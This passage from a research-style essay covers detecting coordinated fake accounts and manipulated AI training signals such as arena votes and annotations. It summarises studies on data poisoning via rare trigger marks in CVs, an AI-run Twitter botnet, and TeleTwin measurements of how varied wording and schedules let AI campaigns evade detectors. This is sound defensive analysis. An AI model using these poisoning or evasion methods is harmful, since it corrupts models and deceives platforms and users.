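Confessions and seized records come from real operators and can reveal accounts that a detector missed, but they cover only operators who got caught. If police seize a list of 500 accounts and the site had flagged 300 of them, the site's recall for that operator was 60%.

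There is almost no ground truth of this kind for AI training signals. The Reddit user's claim to have manipulated the arena's votes remains unconfirmed. The best example is probably the ChinaCrowds task, where six suspected workers were found to share a bank account.

Platform announcements are usually less useful. In August 2026, X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, X gave no further detail about the operators, their ties to China or what the other accounts were doing, so outsiders can't use the case to test a detector.

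When operators use an AI company's products, their prompts can show the company what they intended, which posts alone often can't. TechRadar also describes an OpenAI investigation of accounts whose users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese, often asked for English output, and produced posts criticising American data centres. An AI company might notice a customer asking for hundreds of fake product ratings, although operators can avoid such detection by running an open model on their own computers.

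### Innocent groups that look coordinated

A teacher might ask 30 students to try the same prompt in an arena during a lesson. Their votes would arrive within an hour, from one IP address and with nearly identical prompts, which are three separate signs of a single operator. Checking whether the votes favor one model could clear the students. If each student votes in ten battles and the arena shows 300 models equally often, each model appears in about two of the class's 300 battles. An operator promoting one model has to keep voting until that model has appeared many times.

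Coordination is harder to rule out in offices, because colleagues may share a network address for years and have similar tastes. Staff at an AI company might all favour its model without being told to. An arena could still reasonably exclude their votes because of the conflict of interest, without treating the accounts as fake.

If only 100 voters speak a small language and 50 of them are in the suspected group, it may be impossible to build a fair null model for that language, because half the voters it is based on would be suspects.

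Paid workers may make the same mistakes because they follow the same guidelines. The company could check for this by comparing their answers to questions the guidelines don't cover. The workers should agree less on those questions if their agreement came from the guidelines, whereas accounts that copy one person should still agree.

False alarms may harm political activists most. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025), a study of videos about the 2024 US election, warns that a detector could label legitimate activism as inauthentic, or that someone could use it to suppress dissent. The right threshold therefore depends on what happens after a flag. Ignoring an honest vote does little harm, but an honest annotator who is dismissed loses their income, so the company should investigate before dismissing anyone.

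### Whether to filter openly organised users

Some groups coordinate without pretending to be unconnected. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar et al., 2023) studies people who agree to change their own data so that a company's model treats them better. In one example, freelancers add a small, harmless mark to their CVs so that the model associates the mark with a particular skill.

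How many people this takes depends on how rare the mark is. For an ideally trained model, the share of the data that the group must control is at most

α = ξΔ / (1 − S + ξΔ),

where S is the success rate the group wants and ξ is how often the mark appears in ordinary data. Δ measures how strongly the ordinary data favour a different answer when the mark is present, and is at most 1. If one CV in 10,000 already has the mark and Δ is 1, a 90% success rate takes no more than 0.1% of the data. If one in ten has it, the limit rises to 50%. This fits the poisoning experiments, in which rare trigger phrases needed very little data.

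In tests on 25,000 CVs, changing both the text and the skill labels worked with fewer than 125 of them (0.5%). When members could change only the text, getting the chosen skill onto the model's list took 1% to 5% of the data, depending on the skill, and the method didn't reliably make it the model's first choice.

This looks like poisoning to a detector, but Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial" because the members are legitimately pursuing their own interests. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) acknowledges that its related work on music playlists is technically close to "shilling", in which fake users promote an item. Unlike shilling, the work requires the altered playlists to remain useful to their owners.

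The case for leaving such groups alone is strongest when people have little other power. Gig workers, for example, depend on rankings they can't negotiate. *Data Leverage* (2020) describes withholding data and coordinated poisoning as ways for the public to pressure technology companies. A company that filtered out every organised complaint could ignore concerns that many of its users share.

However, a group's success can harm other users. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024) examines campaigns by millions of fans to make their idols more visible on social media. It finds that these campaigns expose gaps in how platforms govern themselves, but can also distort results and crowd out public discussion. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025), the outcome of competing campaigns depends on the groups' sizes and how well their aims align, so a company that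 ignores organised activity may end up rewarding whichever group organises best.

Unlike an operator with fifty fake accounts, an open campaign has to persuade people to join. This is an obstacle because members bear the burden of taking part, while outsiders may get much of the benefit anyway. Hardt and colleagues show that joining becomes worthwhile only once a group is large enough.

I think the answer depends on what the signal is for. An arena's ranking is supposed to reflect its users' preferences, so if fans are 2% of visitors but cast 20% of the votes, the arena could give each of their votes about a twelfth of the normal weight. That would reduce their share to 2% while still counting their votes. A company looking for faults in its product should judge an organised complaint on its merits. In both cases, lying about how many people are taking part is a much better reason for exclusion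 than being organised.

### How early AI-run accounts gave themselves away

In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), Yang and Menczer of Indiana University reported a network of Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. They searched for the phrase "as an ai language model", which ChatGPT often used when refusing a request. Some operators had posted these refusals by accident. The search returned 9,112 accounts, but about three quarters of a sample of 100 seemed to be people sharing or discussing ChatGPT's answers.

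More usefully, the researchers then noticed that some of the suspicious accounts kept linking to the same three websites. Following those links led to 1,140 accounts, which followed each other heavily. Two of them were about 12 times as likely to reply to each other as two of the other accounts that had posted the phrase. The leading detectors of AI-written text, by contrast, couldn't tell the bots from real people.

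A simple filter would have blocked the accidental refusals, so this method would catch few competent operators today. The shared websites were harder to hide because promoting them was apparently the network's purpose. The study can't show how many other networks avoided both mistakes.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect much more capable successors. They define a malicious swarm as AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals in varied ways, and adapt to people's reactions. Such agents need little supervision and can work across several sites. They can also vary their tone, slang and schedule, so their accounts may not look suspiciously alike. The article includes no measurements of how well detectors identify such swarms.

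### Measuring what AI hides

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, provide some of those measurements. They planted AI-written campaigns among real messages from up to 195 Telegram channels covering the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. Each campaign had 5 to 20 fake channels that imitated the style of real ones. Each fake channel posted ten ordinary messages a day, plus either one or four that promoted a fictional claim.

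The table gives the probability that a fake channel looks more suspicious than an ordinary one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Evidence | Easier campaigns | Harder campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1 when channels copied each other | 0.36–0.53 when each used its own wording |
| Posting at the same time | 0.95–0.97 within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 over six hours |
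| Similar meaning, in any language | 1.00 with four campaign messages a day | 0.87–0.94 with one a day and a vague claim |

Wording and schedules therefore become poor evidence once an operator uses a language model. Similarity of meaning remains much more reliable, and even matched Russian messages with English ones. But the last result in the table is worse than it looks, because on average no more than one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign.

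The detector's formula helps to explain why. For two channels with nᵢ and nⱼ messages, it calculates

w = matching messages / √(nᵢ × nⱼ)

and then adds up each channel's five highest values. If each campaign message matches only its counterpart on the other channel, four matches out of 14 daily messages give w = 0.29 and a total of about 1.4. One match out of 11 gives a total of 0.45. In a week that the researchers measured, a tenth of the ordinary channels scored 0.44 or more, simply because they covered the same news.

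To catch 80% of the fake channels in the hardest campaign, the detector had to flag 16.6% of the ordinary ones, or about four ordinary channels for every fake one it caught. It wrongly flagged about 30% of channels devoted to alternative views of geopolitics, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli ones. A different detector, which compared wording, flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels during the June 2025 war. These percentages are rough because there were only eight Israeli channels, but they show that the choice of detector can determine which community's channels are wrongly flagged.

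### Evidence that persists

If each account in a campaign posts a quarter as often, the campaign needs four times as many accounts to publish the same number of messages. Language models can write the messages at almost no cost, but they don't supply bank accounts, phone numbers or network addresses. Campaigns that post less often per account should therefore leave more evidence of shared infrastructure and payments, although the Methbot case shows that an operator can disguise its infrastructure.

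An operator can give every account its own personality, but the accounts must all still vote for the favoured model or repeat the chosen claim. In an arena, the direction of votes is therefore more durable evidence than the wording of prompts, although honest fans of a model produce the same voting pattern.

### Whether AI helps defenders

Schroeder and colleagues recommend testing detectors against simulated swarms, but *TeleTwin* shows a danger in simulating the ordinary accounts too. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis replaced most of the ordinary channels with AI agents, every detector failed, and even the one based on meaning scored only about 0.6. The simulated ordinary channels all used the same language model and were about 40 times as similar to each other as real ones.

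The fake channels also posted more ordinary messages in this test, about 45 a day instead of 10. By the formula above, this alone would have cut their score from 1.4 to about 0.4. That is still higher than most real channels scored, so the uniform background probably explains most of the failure. A developer should therefore plant AI-run accounts among real contributors where possible. Real contributors may also become more uniform as more of them use the same few chatbots.

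The best evidence that AI helps defenders comes from detectors that compare accounts with each other. The *TeleTwin* detector used a small language model to compare meanings and found reworded and translated campaigns that older methods missed.

AI has done less well at judging accounts one at a time. In La Gatta and colleagues' experiment, one language model called almost every account a bot, and a larger one was right only 48% of the time. Training the larger model on other bots from the same campaigns raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.48 to 0.75. That was only modestly better than the 0.68 it would have scored by calling every account a bot. A developer also wouldn't have such examples when a new campaign began.

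La Gatta and colleagues found that combining AI predictions with people's reports worked better than using either alone. Some of their combinations gave more weight to participants who had been accurate in the same experiment. A real site could identify accurate reporters only by auditing their past reports. Still, people and AI detectors tended to flag different accounts, which is a good reason to use both.

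Adding more AI auditors doesn't necessarily reduce false alarms. *MAG-Bot* (2026) has several of them examine an account's language, behaviour and context before another model makes the final decision. This caught bots that a single model had missed, especially ones with convincing profiles but little activity. However, it also wrongly flagged more accounts that people run for institutions. Those accounts may reveal as little about the person behind them as the bots do.
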